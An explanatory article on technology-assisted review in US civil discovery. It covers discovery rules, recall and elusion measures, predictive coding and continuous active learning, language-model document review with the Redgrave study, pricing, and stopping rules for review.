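# Technology-assisted review: machine help for checking document collections too large to read

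## What a party must hand over, and how a search is scored

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a way of searching a large document collection in which software ranks or labels documents using human decisions or instructions, so that people read only some of them. It is used mainly in American civil lawsuits, where each side must search its own files for what the other side has requested. Lawyers used to read the files themselves, but once businesses moved their correspondence onto computers, there were too many to read. Since 2012, when a federal court first approved TAR, lawyers have passed much of the search to software. Some of that software is a classifier that learns from documents lawyers have labelled, a method called predictive coding. More recently, lawyers have also used large language models, which label each document from written instructions.

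### The duty to search

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties obtain evidence from each other before trial. In US federal civil cases, a party seeks documents through a request for production under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A request might cover all communications about the safety testing of a certain product, and a document that falls within it is called responsive. The side that holds the files, the producing party, normally has 30 days to answer in writing. It searches its files and gives the receiving party (the "requesting party" in court papers) a selection of documents called the production.

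Under Rule 26(b)(1), in the current text printed in the University of Iowa's *Rules and Laws for Civil Actions* (2025), a party may obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". Proportionality depends on factors such as the money at stake, the parties' resources and whether the burden of the search outweighs its likely benefit. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, stress that the test is whether a document is responsive, meaning that it falls within the request, regardless of its importance. A dull email therefore counts as much as a damning one. Other legal systems require less disclosure. A party to a German lawsuit can demand only documents that it can identify individually, and England and Wales have traditionally limited the duty to documents that a party relies on or that help or harm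 any party's case.

A producing party may hold back responsive documents that are privileged, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client and material prepared for the lawsuit. It must disclose that it has done so and describe the documents well enough for the other side to judge the claim, which in practice means providing a list called a privilege log. Deciding on privilege takes legal training, so it is often done in a second review, covering only the documents already judged responsive. If the party produces a privileged document by mistake, it can demand it back, but Oard and Webber see two weaknesses in this remedy. A court may decide that a careless party has given up the privilege, unless the judge has ruled that out in an earlier order. An opponent who has read the document may also be unable to think about the case as they did before.

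Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer (or a party without one) to sign every response to a discovery request, and the signature certifies certain things to the best of the signer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". The rule doesn't define that phrase, but the committee behind it explained it in a 1983 note, reprinted by GovInfo (2011), the federal government's document service. The standard is objective, so the lawyer's investigation and the conclusions drawn from it must be reasonable in the circumstances, in the court's judgment. The lawyer may rely on what the client says where appropriate. The signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable effort to make sure the client has provided all the responsive documents available to it, but doesn't guarantee that the production is complete. If a lawyer signs in breach of the rule and without substantial justification, the court must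 impose a sanction.

Rule 37(a)(4), by contrast, treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes the result as a tension between completeness on one side and burden and cost on the other. The rules don't specify what percentage of the responsive documents a reasonable search must find.

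Courts do punish parties whose lawyers sign discovery responses without first investigating. In the Branhaven case, described by the law firm Carlton Fields in *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, the plaintiff's lawyer signed a response offering documents before the plaintiff's side had obtained access to the email servers. The court held the plaintiff and the lawyer jointly liable for the defendants' costs of processing the documents that turned up later and for their legal fees in exposing the violation.

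### Who runs the search, and who loses by it

In Branhaven there had been practically no search, which is comparatively easy to prove. A search that missed documents is much harder to catch, because the producing party conducts it. The 1983 note leaves the primary responsibility for discovery with the litigants, so the producing party chooses the tools, instructs the readers and, unless a court shifts the expense, pays for the work. Each additional responsive document costs it money to find and may help the opponent win. The receiving party has the opposite interest but, as Oard and Webber point out, must write its request without seeing the files. It then depends on its adversary to carry out the request.

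A party that objects to a request must state whether it is withholding anything on that ground, and privileged documents go on the log. But no list shows the documents that the search missed or that a reader marked as non-responsive. A party that learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it, but a party that never checks the documents its review excluded has little chance of finding out. The receiving party can ask a judge to order more. If it loses and the court finds that the motion lacked substantial justification, it or its lawyer must pay the other side's costs of opposing the motion under Rule 37.

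Discovery involves many borderline calls, such as whether an ambiguous email falls within the request or whether another week of searching is worth the money. The people making them work for the side that benefits when the answer is no, and this conflict of interest matters even when they act in good faith.

The receiving party also has a bad incentive, because it can ask for a great deal at someone else's expense. In litigation over the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a court order let individual defendants choose the search terms for the files of OFHEO, a federal agency that was not a party to the case. eDiscovery Law's *Court Enforces Agreement Regarding Search Terms* (2009) reports that the defendants submitted over 400 terms, which matched about 660,000 documents. The agency hired 50 contract lawyers and spent more than $6 million, over 9% of its total budget, but the court still held it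 in contempt. Rule 26(f) is meant to prevent such fights by requiring the two sides to meet early and write a discovery plan that covers any issues about electronic files.

### Why nobody reads everything

University Times' *Electronic information explosion poses retrieval-effort challenge* describes how Jason Baron, then a lawyer at the US National Archives, had to search some 20 million White House emails for material about tobacco. Keywords such as "tobacco", "smoking" and "tar" reduced the 20 million to 200,000, or 1%. Baron and 25 lawyers and archivists spent six months reviewing those, judged 100,000 of them relevant and turned 80,000 over to the other side. Some false hits came from "PMI", which was meant to catch the Philip Morris Institute but also caught presidential management interns. Reading the 200,000 could not show how many relevant emails were among the 19.8 million that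 the keywords had excluded.

Baron estimated that 100 people working ten hours a day would take 54 years to review a billion documents. That is about 50 documents an hour for each reader, every day of the year, which is optimistic. According to figures collected by Oard and Webber, readers averaged between 20 and 25 documents an hour in tests of legal searching run from 2006 to 2008 at TREC, a US government-sponsored conference that compares search systems. At 25 an hour, a million documents would take one person 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of full-time work. Real reviews can be even slower. Oard and Webber cite one in which 225 lawyers checked 1.6 million documents for both responsiveness and privilege, and each needed nearly 2,000 hours.

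Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, write that parties now seldom read every document except in the smallest matters. Parties usually cull the collection first, removing documents by search term, date or custodian (the person whose files they are), and then read what remains. Even after culling, non-responsive documents often outnumber responsive ones ten to one.

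### The measures

Any search, by people or by software, can miss responsive documents or select ones that are not responsive. The measures below count these two kinds of mistake. They come from research on search engines and apply to manual review as well as to TAR. Lawyers learned of them mostly through TAR, which has led to what Grossman and Cormack call a popular misconception that a firm can avoid the measures by having people read the documents.

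Take an invented collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are responsive. A review selects 10,000 documents, and 8,000 of those are responsive.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 8,000 (true positives, TP) | 2,000 (false positives, FP) | 10,000 |
| Discard pile | 2,000 (false negatives, FN) | 988,000 (true negatives, TN) | 990,000 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

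Six figures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of all responsive documents that the review found | TP / (TP + FN) | 8,000 / 10,000 = 80% |
| Precision: share of the selected documents that are responsive | TP / (TP + FP) | 8,000 / 10,000 = 80% |
| F1: recall and precision in one number | 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) | 80% |
| Prevalence: share of the collection that is responsive | (TP + FN) / all documents | 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1% |
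| Elusion: share of the discard pile that is responsive | FN / (FN + TN) | 2,000 / 990,000 = 0.2% |
| Accuracy: share of all documents labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all documents | 996,000 / 1,000,000 = 99.6% |

Recall and precision are equal in this example only because the review happened to select as many documents as there were responsive ones. In a real case, nobody knows the figures in the "Responsive" column. The parties have to estimate them from samples, and competent lawyers will disagree about which documents are responsive.

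The receiving party cares most about recall. Precision matters more to the producing party, which pays to have false positives read and may hand over documents its opponent had no right to see. In one case that Grossman and Cormack cite, a court counted over-production of more than 30% among its reasons for finding that a party had waived privilege. Software that scores documents needs a cut-off, and a higher one generally raises precision and lowers recall, as the software company Relativity explains in *Review validation statistics*, part of the manual for its review platform. If a party hands over all 1,000,000 documents, its recall is 100% and its precision is 1%, the same as the prevalence. If it hands over only one document that it is sure is relevant, its precision is 100% and its recall is 0.01%.

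F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and it falls closer to the lower of the two. For example, 40% recall and 60% precision give an F1 of 48%. F1 is useful for ranking search systems but less useful for judging a production, because it treats missing a responsive document and including an unresponsive one as equally bad. A review with 80% recall and 40% precision has the same F1, 53%, as a review with 40% recall and 80% precision, even though the first found twice as many of the responsive documents.

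Accuracy is close to useless as a measure because non-responsive documents vastly outnumber responsive ones. A review that selected nothing would label 990,000 of the 1,000,000 documents correctly, for an accuracy of 99.0% and a recall of zero. The review in the table finds 8,000 more responsive documents, but its accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher.

Elusion has the same defect, which causes more trouble here because lawyers rely on elusion. Oard and Webber explain that it is attractive because it is easy to estimate: a reviewer can draw a random sample from the discard pile and count the responsive documents in it. But where responsive documents are rare, elusion is low even if the search is poor. The review that selected nothing has an elusion of 1%. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million documents were responsive, and that a review found 200 of them and selected nothing else.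 Its recall would be only 20%, but its elusion would be 0.08%, less than half the figure in the table.

Judging completeness requires converting elusion into a number of documents. Elusion multiplied by the size of the discard pile gives the number of responsive documents missed, and recall is the number found divided by the number found plus the number missed. People skip this step. Grossman and Cormack quote a software vendor's 2012 customer story in which reviewers overturned only 2% of the non-responsive labels and so "felt confident we had identified all potentially responsive documents". If the discard pile held 990,000 documents, a 2% rate would mean 19,800 were missed, and if the search had found 8,000, recall would be 29%.

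The result also depends on which pile the sample comes from. A discard pile contains both documents that a lawyer read and rejected and documents that nobody opened, but Relativity computes its elusion rate only on documents that no reviewer has coded. Suppose that lawyers read 20,000 of the million documents, selected 10,000 and rejected 10,000, and that 1,500 of the 2,000 missed documents were among those they rejected. Only 500 then remain in the 980,000 unread documents, an elusion of 0.05%. If the producing party assumes that its lawyers made no mistakes, it will calculate recall as 10,000 out of 10,500, or 95%, when the true figure is 80%. Douglas Forrest criticizes this calculation in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. He is a consultant to plaintiffs' lawyers, whose side usually receives the documents.

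A recall figure also means little unless the reader knows at which stage counting began. If the producing party had already culled its files by search term, the table omits the documents lost at that stage. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If search terms had removed half of the responsive documents before the remaining million were reviewed, the review's 80% recall would be 40% overall. Grossman and Cormack observe that parties too often measure only the software's stage, tacitly assuming that the culling before it and the human review after it were flawless.

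Recall also gives every document the same weight. The score is 80% whether the 2,000 documents that the review missed are all duplicates of a meeting notice or include the one email that would have decided the case.

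## Running the review with a trained classifier or a language model

A review can lose responsive documents at every stage, so it helps to know the stages before comparing the software. Most reviews go through them in this order:

1. Collect: the producing party copies the email accounts, shared drives, phones and chat logs of the custodians who are likely to hold responsive documents.
2. Remove duplicates: software extracts each file's text, dates, senders and recipients, and runs optical character recognition (OCR) to turn scanned pages into text. It then computes a code, called a hash, for each file. Identical files have the same hash, and the software keeps one copy.
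3. Cull: the party narrows the collection with search terms and other filters.
4. Turn documents into features: software breaks each text into words or fragments that a classifier can count.
5. Label: lawyers read some documents and mark each as responsive or non-responsive.
6. Rank: the classifier scores the documents that nobody has read.
7. Select: the party takes everything above a cut-off score, or has lawyers read down the ranking and takes what they mark as responsive.
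8. Screen for privilege: lawyers pull out the privileged documents and log them.

Language-model review replaces steps 4 to 6, and lawyers label only a sample, to test their instructions to the model.

At step 7 the producing party has to decide whether lawyers will read the documents the software selects. In lawsuits they usually do, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020), because the party wants to withhold non-responsive and privileged documents and to learn about its own case. Some parties hand over the selection unread in some "second requests" (the document demands that US antitrust agencies make when they investigate a merger) and in cases where money is short or few documents are likely to be privileged. They still have to protect their privilege, typically by searching the selection for the names of lawyers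 and law firms and reading only the hits.

Grossman and Cormack advise against culling by search term before TAR. Lawyers once used keywords to avoid reading many irrelevant documents, but TAR already does that, and keywords do it badly. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, lawyers and paralegals searched a collection about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the responsive documents. Across 51 requests, they had found 20% on average. In the TREC legal tests, search terms had an average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. If search terms, software and human reviewers each have a recall of 85%, the whole review finds 61% of the responsive documents. Without the search terms, it would find 72%.

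Many parties cull with search terms anyway, either because a search is the only practical way to get files out of a cloud service or because their vendor charges by volume. Grossman and Cormack advise them to use very broad terms. According to *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, courts will probably let parties cull with suitable search terms before a language-model review too, because of a June 2026 ruling in Schulte v. LinkedIn.

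### How a classifier scores a document

A classifier works on numbers, so the software first has to turn each text into a list of numbers. Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014) split documents into overlapping four-character pieces, so that "heater" became "heat", "eate" and "ater". Each document became a list of about a million ones and zeros showing which pieces it contained. The study used only about the first 30,000 characters of each document, so a responsive passage on page 40 of a long report could not affect the report's score.

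Grossman and Cormack name two algorithms as the most effective in TAR, logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM). Both can give each feature a weight and add up the weights of the features that a document contains:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the document contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, w is the feature's weight, and b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes 88%. An SVM represents documents as points in space and finds the boundary that best separates the responsive ones from the rest. The further a document is from the boundary on the responsive side, the higher it ranks.

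Suppose a request is for documents about the safety testing of a heater. To keep the arithmetic short, this classifier uses only five words and b is zero. It learns by a crude rule that adds 1 to the weight of every word in a document labelled responsive and subtracts 1 from the weight of every word in a document labelled non-responsive. After earlier labels, "heater" has a weight of 2 and "test" has a weight of 1. "Invoice", "smoke" and "scorched" are still at 0.

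A lawyer now reads the two top-ranked documents, which both contain "heater" and "test" and so score 3. One is an engineer's note about smoke and a scorched plug in a heater test, and the lawyer marks it responsive. The other is an invoice for renting the heater test room, which the lawyer marks non-responsive. "Heater" and "test" each gain 1 and lose 1, so they stay where they were. "Smoke" and "scorched" rise to 1, and "invoice" falls to −1. The scores of three unread documents change as follows:

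| Unread document | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoice for heater parts" | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| "Invoice for phone system test" | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "Customer reports smoke and scorched carpet" | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The customer complaint moves from last place to first, although it contains neither "heater" nor "test". A keyword search for those two words would have missed it. A real classifier has many thousands of features and recalculates all the weights from all the labels, but it learns vocabulary in the same way.

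Some products instead use nearest neighbour, an algorithm that gives each document the label of the most similar document a lawyer has read. Vendors often sell it as "latent semantic indexing". Grossman and Cormack rate it as much less effective and trace several popular beliefs about TAR to it, including that a few mislabelled training documents will ruin a review. Anyone buying or judging a review should therefore ask which algorithm the product uses.

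### Training once

In the older method, which the industry calls TAR 1.0, lawyers train the classifier, stop, and then apply it to the whole collection.

1. Lawyers label a seed set, drawn at random or from the results of a keyword search.
2. The software trains a classifier on it.
3. Lawyers label more documents. In passive learning a person picks these or draws them at random. In active learning the classifier picks them, usually by choosing the documents it is least certain about, those with scores near the boundary.
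4. They stop when further labels no longer improve the classifier much, a point that practitioners call stabilization.
5. The classifier scores every document, and the party chooses a cut-off and treats everything above it as selected.

The main attraction is that the amount of labelling can stay fixed. A few thousand labels may be enough whether the collection contains 5,000 responsive documents or 500,000, which suits a party that will hand over the selected documents without reading them. If a sample then shows that recall is too low, the party can lower the cut-off and accept more false positives. Step 4 is difficult because somebody has to judge when the classifier is good enough, and stopping too early can be expensive. If the seed set lacks some type of responsive document, the classifier can also learn to miss that type, which a producing party could exploit.

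### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL), or TAR 2.0, has no separate training phase. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version that needs only one responsive document to begin:

1. Find one responsive document with a search, or write an artificial one from the text of the request.
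2. Draw 100 random documents from the collection and provisionally label them non-responsive.
3. Train an SVM on these and on everything that lawyers have labelled so far.
4. Throw away the 100 provisional labels.
5. Show lawyers the highest-scoring documents that they have not yet read.
6. Add the lawyers' labels to the training set.
7. Return to step 2 with a new random 100 and a slightly larger batch, and go on until the lawyers have found enough.

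The provisional labels are needed because a classifier learns from both relevant and irrelevant documents, and the lawyers have so far supplied only relevant ones. In a collection with a prevalence of 1%, about 99 of the 100 provisional labels will be right, and a wrong one lasts for only one round. Lawyers see one document in the first round and two in the second. After that, each batch is about a tenth larger than the last, rounded up, so the classifier gets frequent corrections while it has few examples to learn from. Deciding what counts as "enough" is a separate problem.

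CAL first gives lawyers the documents most likely to be responsive, so they see the strongest evidence early, when it can still shape the case. If new files arrive or the lawyers change their minds about what the request covers, the next round adjusts. Nobody has to judge whether the classifier is good, because it only chooses the next batch. The drawback is that lawyers must read every document they select. If the collection contains 300,000 responsive documents, they avoid reading the irrelevant ones but still have a very large review.

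### Comparisons of training methods

Cormack and Grossman's 2014 study simulated eight reviews, four on TREC topics and four from real legal matters. Labels from earlier reviews replaced the lawyer's judgments. The researchers counted how many documents the lawyer would have to read, during and after training, to find 75% of the responsive ones. The table gives the results in thousands of documents. For the methods that train once, "best case" means the researchers used hindsight to choose the best time to stop training.

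| Matter | Responsive documents | CAL | Train once on uncertain documents, best case | Same, stopping at 2,000 labels | Train once on random documents, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| 202 | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
| 203 | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| 207 | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| A | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| B | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
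| C | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

Training on randomly chosen documents performed worse than CAL in all eight matters. Training once on uncertain documents came close to CAL, but only when the point to stop training was chosen in hindsight. In matter A, a lawyer who stopped training after 2,000 labels would have had to read 210,000 documents instead of 12,000, and could not have known at the time exactly when to stop.

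CAL also failed on matter 203 when the researchers started with 1,000 random documents instead of keyword hits. Only two of those documents were responsive, and CAL then needed 637,000 of the collection's roughly 724,000 documents to reach 75% recall. Starting with a simple, quickly written keyword search avoided this.

The study also suggests that a senior partner doesn't have to do the training. In matter A, CAL worked even though only 31% of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked responsive were responsive by the final standard.

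These results favour CAL partly because the researchers assumed that a lawyer reads every selected document, which is the situation CAL is for, and because prevalence never exceeded 4%. They expected CAL's lead over random training to shrink in collections where 10% or more of the documents are responsive. Cormack and Grossman also have a stake in the outcome because they developed CAL and hold trademarks on its name.

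Two years later, a TREC competition called the Total Recall track tested whether skilled people could improve on such a program by running their own searches. The teams looked for documents on 34 topics in a collection of Jeb Bush's emails, and a server told them whether each document they submitted was relevant. On a topic with 38 relevant documents, for example, a team's score was the fraction of its first 38 submissions that were relevant. The automatic baseline, which used only a short description of the topic and the server's answers, scored 0.71 on average. Two human-assisted efforts scored 0.67 and 0.51.

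Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) acknowledge in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that the gap between 0.71 and 0.67 could easily be chance. But the team with 0.67 had read more than a hundred documents per topic, on average, before submitting any. When the researchers gave the other entries an equal allowance, the scores became 0.79 for the baseline, 0.67 and 0.61. That team also objected to the official relevance labels, so the researchers rescored everyone with the team's corrected labels, and the baseline still drew level, at 0.74 to 0.73. This second result matters because the researchers ran the track and supplied the baseline themselves. People did beat the program on some topics.

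### Instructing a language model

A language model needs no training labels from the case, which changes the lawyers' work. They proceed roughly like this:

1. Draft instructions from the request, explaining the dispute, the people and products involved, and what does and doesn't count as responsive.
2. Label a sample of documents by hand.
3. Run the instructions on the sample, read the documents where the model and the lawyers disagree, and revise.
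4. Repeat until the disagreements are few or concern cases on which lawyers would differ among themselves.
5. Test the final version on a fresh sample, because instructions revised many times against the same documents will fit those documents better than any others.
6. Run it on the whole collection.
7. Check a selection of the labels, together with the reasons and quotations that the model gives for them.

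The best-documented example comes from the law firm Redgrave, which used Relativity's language-model tool, aiR for Review, on 45,004 documents about the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. The standard was hard to apply because a document was responsive only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs. Ray Mangum, one of the study's authors, revised the tool's instructions 43 times over about 18 hours and then ran them once on the collection, according to Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*.

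Reading the model's reasons can help lawyers correct their own calls as well as the model's. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's blog, that the study's subject-matter expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had marked responsive. After seeing the model's reasons, he changed 10 of his calls and kept the other 141. Because he and the model had disagreed on all of these documents, rereading them could only bring his labels closer to the model's. A party that wants a fair check should therefore also have someone reread documents that the model marked non-responsive.

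The labels depend on both the prompt's wording and the model, though most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), on software for screening research papers, cites a pooled analysis of 15 language-model screeners whose recall was 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 92%. Individual studies reached 96% to 100%, depending on model and prompt. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports the result in its title after testing three prompts on nine models from four providers. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that the more capable models it tested were less likely to label a document relevant. If that holds in legal review, a vendor's upgrade could lower recall even when the instructions stay the same, and the party would have to repeat its test.

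In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a real matter. They found that its performance varied by document type and that it was less dependable at sorting documents by legal issue than at judging whether they were responsive.

A trained classifier gives the same document the same score every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a borderline document can get a different label on a second run, and Redgrave's single pass can't show how often that happens. A party can estimate this by running the same sample twice and counting the changed labels, and it should record the model version and the exact instructions. People are inconsistent too. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites earlier work in which an archivist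 judged the same documents twice. His agreement with himself was between 0.60 and 0.81, measured as the number of documents he called responsive both times divided by the number he called responsive at least once.

Long, scanned, encrypted, corrupted and foreign-language documents need a human reader or some other fallback, because a document that the software fails to label may still be responsive. A tool may have to split or shorten a long contract, and with a poor scan the model receives only the text that OCR recovered. This affected the Redgrave result, where aiR reached its highest recall only when the count of selected documents included those it had labelled "marginal" or "error".

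### A language model against a classifier

Redgrave compared aiR with a team of 24 contract lawyers who used Relativity's active-learning tool. The tool ranked the documents, and the lawyers read 34,409 of them in ranked order, which took about 1,123 hours. They read the remaining 10,595 separately. The expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either side's results and found 73 responsive. The language model had found 64 of these, a recall of 88%, and the team had found 47, or 64%. Precision was 29% for the model and 39% for the team.

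Keeling presents this as a faster review that also found more. Cormack and Grossman, to whom Redgrave gave the data, object that the two figures measure different tasks. A document counted for the active-learning side only if a contract lawyer also marked it responsive, while the language model's labels stood on their own. The contract lawyers disagreed with the expert about a third of the documents he called responsive, which capped the recall of any method that gave them the last word. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both tools, the language model's advantage disappeared:

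| Recall by the expert's labels | Language model (aiR) | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers have the last word | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software's selection stands | 88% | 97% |

The objection is sound, but the bottom row is not a fair comparison either. Active learning reached 97% by selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that reviewing that many would usually be disproportionate. The language model's precision implies that it selected only about 22%.

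Their better argument for classifiers is S-CAL, a form of one-time training in which lawyers label a weighted sample and the software estimates how recall and precision change with the cut-off. With 2,000 labels from the contract lawyers, it roughly matched aiR. Reviewers can set its cut-off anywhere on the ranking, whereas aiR offered only two usable settings. The strict one took documents labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive", and the liberal one added marginal cases and errors. The strict setting agreed with the expert better than S-CAL did, though, at 0.42 against 0.36 on the measure used for the archivist. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so these results are weak evidence that either method is better. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) favours classifiers, but its research is on search engines.

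Both camps have an interest in the outcome, since Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL, and Keeling published his summary on the blog of the company that sells aiR. The study covers only one matter and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential, but it shows that a language model given very few labels from lawyers can do a difficult review about as well as established methods.

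The saving in hours depends on whether lawyers read the documents the model selects before producing them. Keeling compares 18 hours with 1,123 and calls it a reduction of about 98%. But the model selected roughly 10,000 documents, and reading them at the contract team's pace of 31 an hour would take another 330 hours or so.

### What each method costs

Prices for language-model review are still unsettled. In the Winter 2026 edition of a trade survey, reported in ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, 53 people in the industry answered as follows when asked for the price per document:

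| Price per document | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below $0.05 | 5.7% |
| $0.05 to $0.10 | 15.1% |
| $0.11 to $0.25 | 15.1% |
| $0.26 to $0.50 | 20.8% |
| Above $0.50 | 7.5% |
| Don't know or not applicable | 35.8% |

Review by lawyers commonly cost between 50 cents and more than a dollar per document. The Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey drew 47 responses. Of the 23 respondents who priced both language-model review and on-site review by lawyers, 18 gave a clearly lower price for the model and none gave a higher one (Robinson, 2026, *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document…*). Sixteen respondents said their main pricing method was a price per document, and 15 said it was a mixture of charges. The samples are small and the figures are self-reported. Robinson, whose company runs the survey, is also marketing chief of a firm that sells these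 services.

Every method also has processing and storage costs. Robinson (2026) reports in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts processing lower and expert testimony higher* that 55% of respondents put the price of processing data when it first comes in below $25 per gigabyte, and 64% put basic hosting below $10 per gigabyte a month. Documents that a language model can't handle may cost extra. In the winter survey, the most common specific answer was that people review these documents at the standard rate.

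The language model costs more overall despite its lower price per document, because it has to label the whole collection. In the earlier example of a million documents, of which 10,000 are responsive, the model costs between $110,000 and $500,000 at 11 to 50 cents per document. Lawyers using CAL might read 20,000 documents, a generous allowance by the standard of the 2014 results, for $20,000 at a dollar each. A classifier trained once on 2,000 labels costs about $2,000 in lawyers' time if nobody reads the documents it selects. Cormack and Grossman's S-CAL program trains and runs in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of turning the documents into features.

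CAL costs more when responsive documents are common. If 300,000 of the million documents were responsive, lawyers using CAL would have to read more than 300,000, at a cost above $300,000. The language model would cost the same as before, so it could be cheaper if the party were willing to produce the documents the model selected without lawyers reading them first. A language model may also be the better choice when the request depends on a fine legal distinction that lawyers can explain in a page but would need many examples to teach a classifier, or when the deadline leaves no time for a large team to read the documents.

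Vendors may make this arithmetic obsolete by including the model in the basic subscription. Benjamin Chi, the director of litigation technology at the law firm Finnegan, wrote that Relativity began including unlimited AI-assisted review in October 2025 and that its competitor Everlaw announced a similar step within weeks. Chi expects a price war. But Cormack and Grossman found in Relativity's documentation that a subscription covers an allowance of AI "units", with extra charges beyond it. The company declined to say how large the allowance and the charges were.

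## Deciding when to stop and estimating what was missed

TAR saves work only if lawyers stop before they have read everything. Take the collection of a million documents again, and suppose that lawyers using CAL have read 20,000 of them and that the other 980,000 contain 500 responsive documents. At a dollar a document, reading the rest would cost $980,000, or nearly $2,000 for each responsive document. But when the lawyers decide whether to stop, they don't know whether 50, 500 or 5,000 responsive documents remain.

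Choosing a cut-off score poses the same problem for parties that train a classifier once. A language model labels the whole collection, so its users don't choose a stopping point, but they still have to estimate what it missed.

### Stopping when few new documents turn up

The simplest stopping rules depend on the yield of recent reading. Under one industry convention, lawyers read in batches of 200 and stop when a batch contains 20 or fewer responsive documents. By then they are reading at least ten documents to find each responsive one, and finding more will probably take even more reading, so the rule fits the legal idea of proportionality. But it does not measure recall. On a difficult topic, the early batches may contain few responsive documents because the classifier has learned little, and the lawyers would stop with most of the responsive documents unread.

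Cormack and Grossman designed the knee method for a recall of 70%. It uses a graph of responsive documents found against documents read, which climbs steeply at first and then bends. Lawyers stop when the rate of finding responsive documents before the bend is at least 6 times the rate after it. If they found 75 per hundred documents read before the bend, they stop when the rate after it has dropped to 12.5 per hundred. They must also have read at least 1,000 documents. The required ratio is higher when they have found fewer than 150 responsive documents (136 after 20 finds, for example), because a short run of bad luck could otherwise make them stop too early.

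Another rule is to stop after reading 2,399 documents plus another 1.2 for every responsive document found. The figure 2,399 is a sample size that was already familiar in e-discovery for a different purpose.

### Estimating recall from the classifier's scores

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed two rules that aim at a chosen recall without any extra labelling. The probabilities that logistic regression gives to documents add up to an expected number of responsive ones. Under the rule called Quant, lawyers stop when this estimate reaches the target:

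estimated recall = sum of probabilities for the documents read / sum of probabilities for all documents

Using probabilities even for documents that lawyers have already labelled lets some errors cancel out. Suppose that lawyers have read 8,000 responsive documents, that 2,000 remain, and that every probability is a fifth too low. The probabilities then sum to 6,400 for the documents read and 1,600 for the rest, which still gives the correct estimate of 80%. Using the lawyers' actual count with the same 1,600 would give 8,000 out of 9,600, or 83%.

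Under QuantCI, lawyers keep reading until the lower end of a 95% confidence interval around the estimate reaches the target. This adds little in a large review, because the interval is narrow. If the 10,000 documents read each had an 80% probability of being responsive, and 20,000 unread ones each had a 10% probability, the interval would be 80% plus or minus about 1.2 points. That precision is misleading because it assumes the probabilities are correct. A classifier that doesn't recognise some type of responsive document will give those documents probabilities near zero, so they will hardly count in the estimate.

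Yang and colleagues simulated 450 reviews on 45 topics in a collection of news articles. The table shows how far recall typically was from the target (the root-mean-square error, in percentage points) and the cost as a multiple of the cheapest possible review. When a rule stopped a review too early, the researchers added the cost of reading further down the ranking until the review reached the target.

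| Stopping rule | Error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer finds in a batch | 50 | 13.7 | 63 | 10.3 |
| Same, but waiting three more batches | 35 | 5.2 | 42 | 3.6 |
| 2,399 rule | 26 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.4 |
| Knee method | 18 | 2.4 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Quant | 27 | 2.9 | 22 | 2.8 |
| QuantCI | 21 | 2.4 | 14 | 3.4 |

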